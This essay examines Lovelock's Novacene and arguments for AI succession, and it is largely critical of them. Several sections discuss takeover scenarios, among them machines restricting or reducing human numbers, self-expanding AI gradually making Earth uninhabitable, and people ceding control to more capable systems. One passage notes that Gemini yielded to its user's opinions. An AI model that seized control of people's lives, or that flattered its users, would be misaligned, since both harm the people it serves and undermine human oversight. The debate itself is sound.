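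Electronic agents might also reach agreements faster than governments do, since they could exchange records and perhaps read one another's code. They would not all have to agree at once. If four of the ten made a binding agreement to pay, each of the four would gain 1 and each of the other six would gain 4. All ten would be better off than if nobody paid, although each of the four would rather be one of the six.

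A single dominant system would not have this problem, because it would receive all 10 units for every 3 it spent. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) says many people expect AI to lead to this outcome, and cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 2019 remark that the company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". But one ruling system is hard to reconcile with natural selection, which needs a varied population. It would also be dangerous for people, because it would have no rival that could restrain it or might find it useful to side with them.

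Cooperation would also be easier if cooling took fewer resources. If a payment cost less than 1 unit, every agent would make it for its own benefit. Governments phased out CFCs under somewhat similar conditions, when a small number of companies made them and affordable substitutes were available. But the cooling methods that take electronic life the fewest resources may be reflective particles or mirrors. These would solve its cooperation problem but also end its need for forests.

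Electronic beings that needed organic life would probably protect it if they could check on one another and punish cheats, or if one of them ruled the rest. Lovelock's fifth premise is therefore plausible under either condition, but he argued for neither. The AI agents of 2026 offer little evidence either way. They can do a good deal of research and programming, but people set most of their tasks, so their work shows more about their abilities than about any aims of their own.

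### Forests cool the planet, people do not

Publicity for the book quickly extended the machines' need for living things to people. Penguin's description of the paperback (2020) states that electronic beings will need Gaia's cooling system, that "Gaia depends on organic life", and that "we will be partners in this project". The Economist's review makes the same jump, saying that electronic beings will have an incentive to conserve humans because they will need "life-forms" to help cool the planet. Appleyard wrote that they would preserve biological life, "including us". Yet in the same article he correctly wrote, "Without us, Gaia would carry on; without Gaia, we would be extinct."

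On Lovelock's account, organic life had cooled the Earth for more than 3 billion years before *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 300,000 years ago. People now work against that cooling by burning fuel and clearing forests. Electronic life that valued organic life only for its cooling would have to regard people as a hindrance.

The sixth premise needs to be considered together with Lovelock's diagnosis of humanity as a disease, which he never fully withdrew. He told Powell that electronic beings would find it better to work with us "in a benevolent way" than to fight us. When Powell objected in the same interview that humans were not keeping the Earth stable, Lovelock agreed and said that part of the problem was "there's just too many of us". In *Novacene* he recalled once expecting Gaia to "flick us aside as an annoying and destructive species" (p. 57). He also wrote that the future would be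 determined by Gaia's survival rather than by "the selfish needs of humans or other intelligent species" (p. 103).

A caretaker that believed all this would have a reason to reduce the number of people, since its task would be to keep the Earth cool and it would accept that people in their present numbers were making the Earth ill. Lovelock had mentioned a billion as a suitable population, about an eighth of the present number. If couples had one child each, the population would roughly halve with each generation and reach a billion after three, or in about a century. A century would seem like a million years to the caretaker, so this gentle method would require enormous patience.

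A caretaker that blamed fossil fuels and forest clearing rather than the number of people could leave everyone alive. It would close the coal mines, build other power stations and decide which land people could farm. This would be far better than killing people, and would probably do more for the climate in the short run, but people would still have lost the power to make these decisions. Lovelock told Powell that anyone who lives on the Earth has to be "a good gardener", but that role doesn't guarantee people's safety, because gardeners also remove plants they don't want.

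Electronic life's need for cooling gives it no reason to protect people, and Lovelock's own diagnosis of humanity as a disease of the Earth could justify restricting them. This doesn't show that electronic life would harm people, but Lovelock needs some other basis for his promise that they would be safe.

### Other reasons to keep people

In the early years, the strongest reason for electronic life to protect people would be that it still needed human workers and their skills. This reason is industrial unless the work itself is ecological, such as planting trees or restoring damaged soil.

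The philosopher Forrest Landry denies that even this kind of dependence could protect us for long. In *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI long term safety*, Roman Yen summarises Landry's dialogue "No People as Pets", which reduces everything people trade to physical labour, intelligence and reproduction. Advanced machines would be stronger and cleverer than people and would not reproduce as people do, so people would have nothing to trade with them. Yen concludes that the machines would have no reason to keep us even as pets.

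The claim that people could never offer machines anything is too strong, since machines depend on human workers now. It is more convincing for a later stage, when machines could build and maintain themselves. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and only about 3 million in 1960, because engines had taken over their work. Horses survived partly because people like them, which suggests that Yen also dismissed too quickly the idea that machines might keep people as pets.

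A better ecological reason for machines to protect people is that a war with them might ruin the biosphere. If electronic life needed forests, it would have reason to avoid a conflict in which people burned them or used nuclear weapons. This may be the most sensible reading of Lovelock's phrase "Gaia will keep the peace". But this incentive would protect people only while they could do serious damage, and it would not prevent a gradual decline in their numbers or power that never led to war.

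The machines' curiosity about us might protect us for longer. The Day describes electronic beings keeping us "as a curiosity" if we are lucky. But they would not need to keep all eight billion of us to satisfy that curiosity.

Lovelock also called people the "parents" of electronic life, and machines' gratitude to their parents could extend to everyone. But human children are grateful partly because they evolved to depend on their parents and partly because their parents cared for them for years. Machines might acquire something similar from the human writing they learn from, or from deliberate training. Their gratitude would then come from how people made them, not from their need for a cool planet.

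Electronic life could easily spare the energy people use, which amounts to about a six-thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. It might be less willing to spare the land, because farming takes up more than a third of the land that is free of ice. A billion people eating as people do now would need about an eighth of that farmland. Needing few resources is not a reason to keep people, but it means that a weak reason, such as mild curiosity, might be enough.

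Most of these reasons could be right, and several might work together. But only the fear of a destructive war and some kinds of labour connect human safety with the biosphere. Steven Poole, reviewing *Novacene* for *The Guardian* in 2019, enjoyed Lovelock's "infectious, almost absurdist optimism" as a change from environmental gloom. He also found some of Lovelock's criticism of logic "ropey" and thought there might still be "reasonable cause for alarm" about an AI takeover. There are good grounds for that alarm, because machines could need organic life without needing people.

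### Freedom in a human zoo

The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, asked about our future with computers, reportedly replied, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Lovelock described much the same future more cheerfully and, according to Poole's review, suggested that people might even be happier under the new rulers. They might be, but as with pets, their owners would decide where they lived and whether they had children.

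Robert Sparrow (2024), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that no amount of kindness from an AI would solve this problem. He uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will. A slave whose master never gives orders is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. On this view, people would lose their freedom as soon as a superior AI could overrule them without having to consider their interests, even if it never did so.

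One could object that, by the same reasoning, an all-powerful God would make everyone unfree, yet many believers do not feel enslaved. This may show that some loss of freedom is bearable, but it does not show that no freedom would be lost. Building a superior AI would also be a human choice, unlike God's existence.

Lovelock had a possible answer to Sparrow. He wrote in the Nautilus extract that electronic beings would quickly become our masters "but for the dominating and overwhelming presence of Gaia". On this account, their need to keep the planet alive would limit their power over us. But although they would suffer from overheating if they destroyed the forests, they would face no comparable penalty for mistreating people. For Pettit, power is compatible with freedom only if those who live under it can hold it to account, which animals in a zoo cannot do.

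Someone who thinks of freedom as being left alone could be more hopeful. A human reserve the size of a continent might leave its inhabitants plenty of choices about work, friendship and art. Their choices about energy, land and children would be the least secure, because those choices affect the climate. If the caretaker also believed that there were too many people, it might well restrict choices about children first.

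### When the machines stop needing us

Even a secure place for humans in the partnership would end with it, and Lovelock described a later stage in which electronic collectors replace plants and the air loses its oxygen. Speaking to Appleyard, he played down the danger by saying that when mammals first appeared, "the things that existed beforehand continued to exist". Small mammals did live alongside the dinosaurs for well over 100 million years, but the arrival of humans is a less comforting comparison. Most of the largest land animals in Australia and the Americas died out in the millennia after people arrived, although scientists disagree about how much of this was caused by changes in climate.

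Landry and his collaborator Remmelt Ellen think something similar would happen to all organic life. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, which introduces a series of essays on their theory, describes it as the claim that self-sufficient AI would gradually evolve to expand itself and eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life. The "substrate" is the material a being is made of. The theory does not assume that the machines are hostile, or even that they begin with bad aims.

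Will Petillo set out the argument in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, with Ellen's help. The argument is that no system, however intelligent, can predict all the effects of its actions, so a machine that repairs, upgrades and copies itself will change in ways it did not intend. Some of these changes will happen to make its parts better at surviving and multiplying, and those parts will become more common. Petillo compares them to cancer cells that escape the immune system. Over time they replace the parts that still serve the original aims, and they change their surroundings in ways that help them survive and spread.

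Those surroundings would not suit us. Remmelt Ellen, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*, points out that a human body works through constant chemical reactions and needs roughly room temperature, while computer hardware is made of materials that hardly react in everyday conditions and take great heat to shape. Yen gives typical ranges of −100 to 500 °C for carbon chemistry and 500 to 3,000 °C for the chemistry of silicon compounds. He adds that machines would do better with less oxygen and water, because both encourage rust, and Lovelock had said much the same. Yen also agrees with Lovelock that finished machines would run more efficiently in the cold, but he expects them to need a great deal of heat to make new parts.

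Lovelock and Petillo disagree more about whether machines would depend on living things than about what machines would like. Petillo writes that humanity has some hope of not destroying the natural world because it would destroy itself too. He thinks AI would have no such restraint, because it is made of different materials and could survive without living things. Under Lovelock's fourth premise, electronic life would need forests to keep cool, so it would have the same reason for restraint as we do. If true, this premise would remove one of the main supports of the theory. But electronic life could probably replace organic cooling fairly easily, in which case the restraint would be temporary and Petillo's fear would be closer to the truth.

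The theory also makes the stronger claim that nothing could stop the process. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that it would cause extinctions throughout the ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen's reasons are that machines would start with ready-made abilities, could copy standard parts quickly and would have much to change about the Earth. These are reasons to expect rapid change, but they do not establish 500 years or any other specific figure.

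Critics focus on the claim that no system could control its own parts well enough to prevent the drift. One reader of Ellen's essay suggested that a large population of copies could keep checking one another's software, shut down any copy that had changed, and put most of their industry on uninhabited planets. Ellen replied that such checks work well for simple errors, such as a wrong digit in a file, but not for complicated effects spread across software, factories and the environment.

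In the comments on *What if alignment is not enough*, another reader noted that engineers already run very complicated systems with few failures, and that greater intelligence should make this easier. A defender of the theory answered with the example of Boeing. The company had tightened its safety procedures after two of its 737 Max aircraft crashed, but part of another 737 Max still came off in flight. Most aircraft land safely every day, though, and the example shows only that controls can fail in unexpected ways, not that failures must accumulate until everyone is dead.

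The theory's defenders say they have a proof. When a reader asked for it, one of them replied that outsiders might not recognise it as a proof because it uses an unfamiliar form of reasoning. Petillo does not say whether he believes the theory and aims only to show that it is plausible. The theory does seem plausible. The claim that machines will spread into our surroundings unless something restrains them deserves to be taken seriously, but nobody has shown publicly that restraint is impossible.

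The theory also describes a version of the public-goods problem, in which parts of a machine that put their own growth first are like the agents that refused to pay for cooling. In the small example, regular inspection could keep all ten agents honest, but Landry and Ellen in effect deny that any inspector could notice enough. Yen adds that even if a single system took over, the same process would prevail in the long run, because the conditions that machines need are toxic to people.

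### Keeping a living planet for its information

In 2026 the environmental journalist Andrew Revkin proposed a different reason for AI to preserve organic life. He and Gray Cox, a philosopher at the College of the Atlantic in Maine, had been discussing whether people should negotiate with advanced AI rather than try to manage it. Revkin agreed that management would probably fail, but he was not sure that negotiation would succeed. He suggested that something that thrives on energy and information would value a planet rich in both. Evolution keeps producing new organisms, so a living planet will always contain more information than a dead one. He hoped that humans would be one of the species AI chose to conserve.

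This idea has an advantage over Lovelock's version, because a mirror can replace a forest's cooling effect but not what can be learned from the forest. Revkin tested the idea on Gemini, Google's AI model, and its response listed three problems. Evolution takes thousands of years to produce much that is new, so a fast-thinking AI might prefer to invent things itself. An AI that had recorded every genome and worked out how ecosystems function might run simulations instead of keeping the originals. It might also decide that the Earth's energy and materials were worth more to it than any biological knowledge.

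When Revkin questioned these points, Gemini withdrew some of them. It said that ecosystems may be too complicated to predict except by letting them run, and that an AI with fusion power or solar collectors in space would lose nothing by leaving the Earth alone. These are reasonable arguments, but Gemini's agreement is not evidence for them. Chatbots often shift towards the opinions of their users, and what a current model writes about a future superintelligence does not show what that superintelligence would want.

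The argument about energy also depends on timing. Electronic life would give up little by leaving the Earth alone once it had spread through the Solar System, but it would give up a good deal while the Earth was still its only home. People would be in most danger during that early period. An AI that wanted to know what ecosystems would do next would have to keep them, because they are so complex, but their complexity does not mean that an AI would want to know.

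Revkin's proposal, like Lovelock's, gives machines a reason to protect organic life but not necessarily people. People are driving many species to extinction, so a machine that collected biological information would have as much reason to restrict people as one that looked after the climate. According to Gemini, an AI that wanted novelty might also prefer upheaval to the stable conditions that civilisation needs, since extinctions clear the way for new species. Gemini advised making human survival an explicit part of any agreement, which implies that the value of biodiversity would not ensure it.

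One reason for machines to protect people is that we are a source of information. Present language models learned most of what they know from human writing, and people produce more of it every day. For an AI that still learned from us, this would be a better reason to keep us than our effect on the climate. But Lovelock expected his electronic beings to understand the universe far better than we do, so they might have little left to learn from us.

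## Would it be good if electronic life replaced us?

Lovelock's seventh premise is that we should welcome electronic life as our successor. How it would treat us during the transition doesn't settle whether we should, because machines could be kind to the last humans and still be a poor replacement for them, or be cruel and later do something magnificent.

Lovelock welcomed electronic life for four reasons. In the Nautilus extract, he called electronic beings "our offspring", since they would descend from systems that people made. He thought they would carry on the universe's growing knowledge of itself. He believed no other intelligence exists, so nobody else could do it. He also suspected the universe might exist for the sake of intelligence.

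Many people who welcome AI succession call the machines our children. The economist Robin Hanson defends this as literal truth in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a thing's descendants are the later things that it causes and that resemble it, with or without DNA. He adds that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and that AI is inheriting most of human culture. But his definition also covers novels, computer viruses and, as he admits, pebbles that someone kicks into other pebbles. Hanson replies that the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit the most from us and are likely to spread furthest. One reader objected that people rarely care about descendants as such, and are attached to particular human beings and to humanity. That seems right. Parents can also hope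 that their children will outlive them without hoping that they will replace everyone else's children.

The belief that we are alone carries more weight. If people are the only beings who understand anything about the universe, it would be terrible to lose them and have nothing in their place. Lovelock's great hope, according to Appleyard, was that electronic life would preserve human consciousness in the cosmos. But this is a reason to have two kinds of intelligent being, not to swap one for the other. Suppose people have a 60 per cent chance of surviving some long period, electronic life has an 80 per cent chance, and the two chances are independent. If both are present at the start, the probability that at least one survives is

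1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92

If electronic life has already replaced us, it is only 0.8. The advantage shrinks if the same disasters would destroy both humans and electronic life, or if each endangers the other.

### The anthropic cosmological principle

For the idea that the universe might exist to produce intelligence, Lovelock relied on *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), by the cosmologist John Barrow and the physicist Frank Tipler. They discussed several principles under that name, and some claim far more than others:

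| Version | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Weak | We can only observe conditions that allow observers like us to exist. |
| Strong | The universe must have properties that allow life to develop at some stage. |
| Final | Intelligent information-processing must arise, and once it has arisen it will never die out. |

The weak version is close to a truism, but it helps explain why we find ourselves in a universe billions of years old, since stars first had to make the carbon in our bodies. The strong version is much more controversial because of the word "must". Barrow and Tipler offered several interpretations, including that the universe was designed to produce and sustain observers. This is close to Lovelock's summary, that it "exists to produce and sustain intelligent life". The final version resembles Lovelock's hope that intelligence will turn the whole cosmos into information. Tipler later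 imagined life taking control of a collapsing universe and performing infinitely many computations before the end. Since 1998, however, astronomers have had good evidence that the universe's expansion is speeding up, which makes a collapse unlikely.

The evidence for a purpose comes from physics. Stars make carbon in large amounts only because the carbon nucleus has an energy level at the right value. The astronomer Fred Hoyle predicted this level in 1953, and experimenters then confirmed it. Several physical constants also seem to lie in the narrow ranges that life needs.

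The standard objection is that we could not have found anything else, because a universe without suitable constants would have nobody in it to measure them. Any observers would find suitable constants whether or not their universe had a purpose, so finding them cannot show that ours has one.

The philosopher John Leslie answered with a story about a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could not have wondered why if they had hit him, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. This is a good reply, and the constants still need an explanation, but purpose is only one possibility. If there are very many universes with different constants, some will permit life by chance. And a designer who chose our constants need not have been interested in intelligence, because the same constants also permit bacteria and produce far more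 dust and empty space than life.

Lovelock's other beliefs make it less likely that the universe was meant to produce intelligence. He called our existence "a freakish one-off" and thought that if the Solar System had taken a billion years longer to evolve, nobody would be here to discuss it. Appleyard mentions estimates of two trillion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, or 2 × 10²³ stars in all. On Lovelock's view, intelligence arose around only one of them, and only just in time, which looks more like luck than purpose.

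Daisyworld had been Lovelock's answer to critics who accused him of giving the Earth a purpose, but he had no comparable answer for the universe. He wrote tentatively of the universe's purpose, "whatever that may be", and told Mossman (2019) that he sometimes wondered whether the universe intended to vanish into "a cloud of intelligence". *When Computers Rule the World*, Gribbin's review of *Novacene*, put the word "purpose" in quotation marks.

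Even a real purpose would not show that succession is good. Turkeys raised for Christmas serve the farmer's purpose, but that gives the turkeys no reason to approve of it.

### From the living Earth to the cosmos

In the books that describe humanity as a disease, the living Earth matters most, and people matter mainly because of what they do to it. By 2016 Lovelock was writing that people's most important task might be to preserve their own capacity for thought. *Novacene* goes further. In the Nautilus extract, the Earth "nurtures the understanders" who will lead the cosmos to self-knowledge, and these understanders are more valuable than the Earth itself. Lovelock expected organic Gaia to die eventually and wrote that people should be "proud as well as sad" about the end of nearly four billion years of biological life. By the standard of the disease books, a species that helped to end organic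 life would be the worst disease the Earth had ever had.

An ecocentrist, someone who values ecosystems for their own sake, would probably not share this pride. The best-known ecocentric rule comes from the American forester Aldo Leopold, who wrote in 1949 that an action is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community". Replacing the whole biotic community with solar collectors fails that test. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth destroying every living thing he can before he dies. No human being suffers from it, yet most people feel that he does wrong. It's hard to see why the destruction would become acceptable if he left an intelligent machine behind.

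The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement asks people to stop having children so that the rest of nature can recover, which would leave forests but no beings who understand them. Lovelock came to accept almost the reverse, a future described at the end of *Novacene* in which beings capable of understanding continue without forests.

An ecocentrist with a more abstract view might value self-regulation and diversity in any material, and so might be satisfied by an electronic ecosystem with millions of interacting kinds of being. Lovelock's image of Gaia in an inorganic coat encourages this view by implying that the same system would survive in a different material. But many ecocentrists value the present biosphere for its particular history and inhabitants, and they would not accept a substitute, even one that was equally diverse and self-regulating.

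An ecocentrist could welcome electronic life as a successor if it took over when land plants were already dying of heat, but should regard it as a disaster if it cleared healthy forests to make room for solar collectors. Lovelock made the two cases look alike by treating the biosphere as already old and frail, though land plants may have well over a billion years left.

Lovelock's case for succession starts out ecological, because a cool planet matters to both organic life and its electronic partners. By the end of *Novacene*, he instead considers the future good because somebody understands the universe, and that understanding would be equally good on a dead planet.

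### Would electronic life be conscious?

If understanding is what matters, we need to know whether electronic beings would experience anything. Lovelock did not settle this. He hoped the cosmos might attain consciousness, which suggests he expected its future inhabitants to be conscious, but he also wondered whether a young electronic being would react with emotion to the shout of victory at a sports event. His 1979 definition of intelligence, which even a thermostat met, does not require consciousness, so a being could be a million times more intelligent than us by that definition and still feel nothing.

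Lovelock's welcome for electronic life depends on one of two assumptions. One is that it would be conscious. Gray (2023), in *The human era is ending*, finds it hard to see why machines couldn't be, since our own minds evolved in the material world and matter can therefore be self-aware. He returned to the point in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, quoting the poet Giacomo Leopardi's remark that we are "matter that thinks". This shows that machines could be conscious, but not that any particular machine would be, since some matter, such as a kidney, is not.

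The philosopher David Chalmers has a more specific argument that machines could be conscious. If the cells of a brain were replaced one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job, the person would go on talking and thinking as before, and it would be strange if their experience faded away without their noticing. This is persuasive for an exact electronic copy of a brain, but electronic life that designed itself might work quite differently. Some neuroscientists, including Christof Koch, hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical structure, and that ordinary computers have almost no consciousness, however clever their programs are. No agreed test exists to decide between these views.

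The alternative assumption is that understanding has value even when nobody is conscious of it. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if no one ever saw either. Someone who agrees might think that a universe containing a complete and correct theory of physics is better than one without it, whoever or whatever holds it. Unlike a book, an unconscious machine could use its knowledge to answer new questions and build things.

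The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the opposing view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to benefit from them, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. His example also weakens Moore's argument, because anyone who prefers the beautiful world is probably imagining themselves looking at it. Lovelock's idea of a cosmos that comes to know itself also loses most of its appeal if the beings that do the knowing aren't conscious.

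Uncertainty about consciousness can be put into a rough calculation. Let c be the chance that electronic life would be conscious, and suppose that a conscious electronic world would be V times as good as a human one, while an unconscious one would be worth nothing. Replacing us is then an improvement on average only if

cV > 1

If c is 10 per cent, the electronic world would have to be more than ten times as good as ours. Lovelock expected beings thousands or millions of times more intelligent than people, so their world would easily pass that threshold if value rose in proportion to intelligence. But few of us think that a brilliant person's life is worth more than an ordinary person's, so it's unclear why value should rise in that way. The calculation also leaves out that nobody could undo the replacement if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

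### Moravec and Sutton

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who published *Mind Children* in 1988, reached conclusions like Lovelock's without appealing to the climate. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes his claim that our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves" by creating AI that will replace us. Moravec thought people should welcome this because "the children of our minds" would flourish. He also imagined that people could take part by having a robot surgeon copy their living brains into a computer, layer by layer.

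Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta helped to found reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In a 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued for the inevitability of succession in four steps:

1. No government or organisation runs the world, and people do not agree on how it should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
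3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. The last seems doubtful among individuals, since the cleverest people do not usually rule, though it fits the relation between humans and other apes better. Countries also phased out CFCs without a world government. Even if all four steps are correct, they don't show that whoever will have power should have it.

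Sutton has separate reasons for thinking positively about succession. People have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and he thinks building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also described four great stages of the universe, which produced stars, planets, life, and now designed beings. In his view, animals and plants copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. The claim about designers doesn't fit the AI of 2026 very well, because engineers train their models and then have to study them to find out how they work. In *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk, Sutton recommended meeting the change "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

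Sutton told Patel that whether to regard AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them feels like a choice. Patel replied that kinship was not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to them. He thought people should at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone shares, but agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with his main argument, because if succession will happen whatever people want, those who object won't have volunteered for it.

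According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when Sutton was asked about AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". His opponents object to the deaths and to losing the people and ways of life they value, and few of them think human DNA is sacred either.

| | Lovelock | Moravec | Sutton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why succession will come | Electronic life thinks and evolves much faster | Machines evolve faster than genes | Power goes to the most intelligent |
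| Why people should welcome it | Understanding of the universe continues | The children of our minds flourish | The universe enters its next great stage |
| What people might do | Help to keep the planet cool, then retire | Copy their minds into machines | Augment themselves or give way |
| Part played by the living Earth | Essential at first | None | None |

Lovelock brings the planet into the argument. Unlike the other two, he gave electronic life a reason to keep the peace during the transition. He also argued that organic life cannot keep its position for ever because the Sun is brightening. That is a good reason to want some successor eventually, but a poor reason to want one this century.

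He also connects two groups that usually disagree. In *The Revolt Against Humanity*, the critic Adam Kirsch argues that radical environmentalists, who condemn technology, and transhumanists, who want to use it to go beyond the human species, both welcome the end of humanity's reign. Lovelock argued from the state of the planet, like the environmentalists, but arrived at the same successors to humanity as the transhumanists.

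### Replies from 2025 and 2026

These views now have an organised following. *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said there that he wanted AI to remain a tool, and the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him most people in the room disagreed. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) called for a new humanism in response.

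Nina Panickssery makes a simpler argument in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that counts only biological humans, but she opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. People have used preferences like this to excuse a great deal of cruelty, but refusing to be replaced is not the same as mistreating others. Her argument doesn't refute Lovelock's judgement, though, because it shows only that people may justifiably resist succession, not that the result would be bad.

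*Alignment and succession* makes the related argument that people may have goals without justifying them objectively, and may keep their share of the universe even if someone proves that another use of it would be better. A reader asked why AIs should not then claim the whole universe on the same grounds. This is a serious problem for the argument, because if neither side owes the other a justification, the stronger side can take what it wants.

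*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) is the reply that bears most directly on Lovelock. It allows that general intelligence might make possible valuable things such as understanding, but asks whether they outweigh the dangers it creates, including nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If general intelligence tends to undermine itself whatever it is made of, electronic life would have the same problem. The paper adds that people would be responsible for the minds they created, even if they gave those minds beautiful experiences. Lovelock wrote very little about what might go wrong for electronic beings, though he wrote a good deal about what they would know.

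*The Memetics of AI Successionism* instead examines why such views spread. It suggests that people find the risks of AI painful to think about, and that an ideology in which replacement is desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves the pain. This may well be true of some believers, but a comforting idea can still be correct. The explanation also only partly accounts for Lovelock's view, as he had written calmly about the end of humanity since the 1980s.

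### Clarke's cyborg and Gray's gods

Not everyone reads *Novacene* as a book about replacement. Clarke (2019), in *Gaia as Cyborg*, connects it with "Cyborgs and Symbionts", Donna Haraway's foreword to *The Cyborg Handbook* (1995). Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word "cyborg" in 1960 to mean a cybernetic organism. Haraway, a scholar of science and feminism, used it for mixtures of organism and machine in which the two can no longer be clearly separated, and she counted Lovelock's Gaia as one. The description fits Gaia because Lovelock conceived of it while working for the space programme and described it in the language of control engineering.

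On this reading, the planet is already a mixture of the living and the technical, and electronic life would change that mixture. This fits the partnership in *Novacene* but not the later stage, when organic life has died. Lovelock's cyborgs have no flesh, so there would then be no mixture left.

John Gray, who had adopted Lovelock's diagnosis of humanity in *Straw Dogs*, called him "one of the great thinkers of our time" at Lovelock's hundredth birthday party, according to Appleyard. Both men thought that humans are not the centre of the world. Gray expects AI to be a "metaphysical shock" because Western religion has taught people that consciousness makes them special.

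But Gray's view of AI is incompatible with Lovelock's hopes about the cosmos. In 2023 he dismissed the idea that evolution tends towards a single godlike intelligence as "a relic of monotheism", and thought the outcome might be more like the warring gods of Homer. He also complained that people who look forward to superhuman beings always imagine them as more knowing, never as funnier or more playful. His article does not discuss Lovelock, but the complaint applies to Lovelock, who denied humans a special status and gave it instead to understanding, the quality in which they take most pride. Gray would miss smaller things that a better physics could not replace, such as a tune or the glance that begins a love affair.

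### Predicting, accepting and promoting succession

People can predict succession without liking it, accept it without helping it along, or work to bring it about. Lovelock's statements include something close to each:

| Attitude | Lovelock's words in the Nautilus extract |
|---|---|
| Predicting | "Our reign as sole understanders of the cosmos is rapidly coming to an end." |
| Accepting | "We should not be afraid of this." |
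| Promoting | "By setting free the cyborgs, there may be a small chance" that they will complete the universe's purpose. |

Most of what Lovelock wrote belongs in the first two rows. He told Appleyard that the change "isn't a takeover of the world; it's an evolution", which is partly a forecast and partly a reassurance. His sentence about setting the cyborgs free goes further because it gives people a reason to act, but he proposed no programme for doing so. He assumed that other people were already building electronic life.

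Even if electronic life will replace us, accepting that outcome needs a separate argument. Everyone will die, but doctors are still right to delay death. Accepting a prediction can also help it come true. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that an ideology might persuade humanity to stop setting its own goals. Its warning covers even successionists who oppose human suffering, because they still allow for our replacement.

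Succession might also happen without anyone promoting it. In *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a Harvard lecture, Dean Ball imagines a company whose AI does everything better than people, so that its human managers only slow it down. Competition gives the owners a strong incentive to step aside, and if this happens throughout the economy, people lose control of it. Ball calls the unspoken expectation of such an outcome the silent consensus, and he opposes it. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi reports that the AI researcher Jan Leike also rejects the idea, but Zvi argues that AI companies have no better plan. The only real alternative Zvi knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

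The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* quotes Sam Altman's 2017 suggestion that humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" unless they merged with it. A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Altman's stated aim differs from that prediction. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

Lovelock accepted that electronic life would replace us, but he asked people to work for the living Earth. In his last articles he was still pressing governments to protect the climate and the forests.
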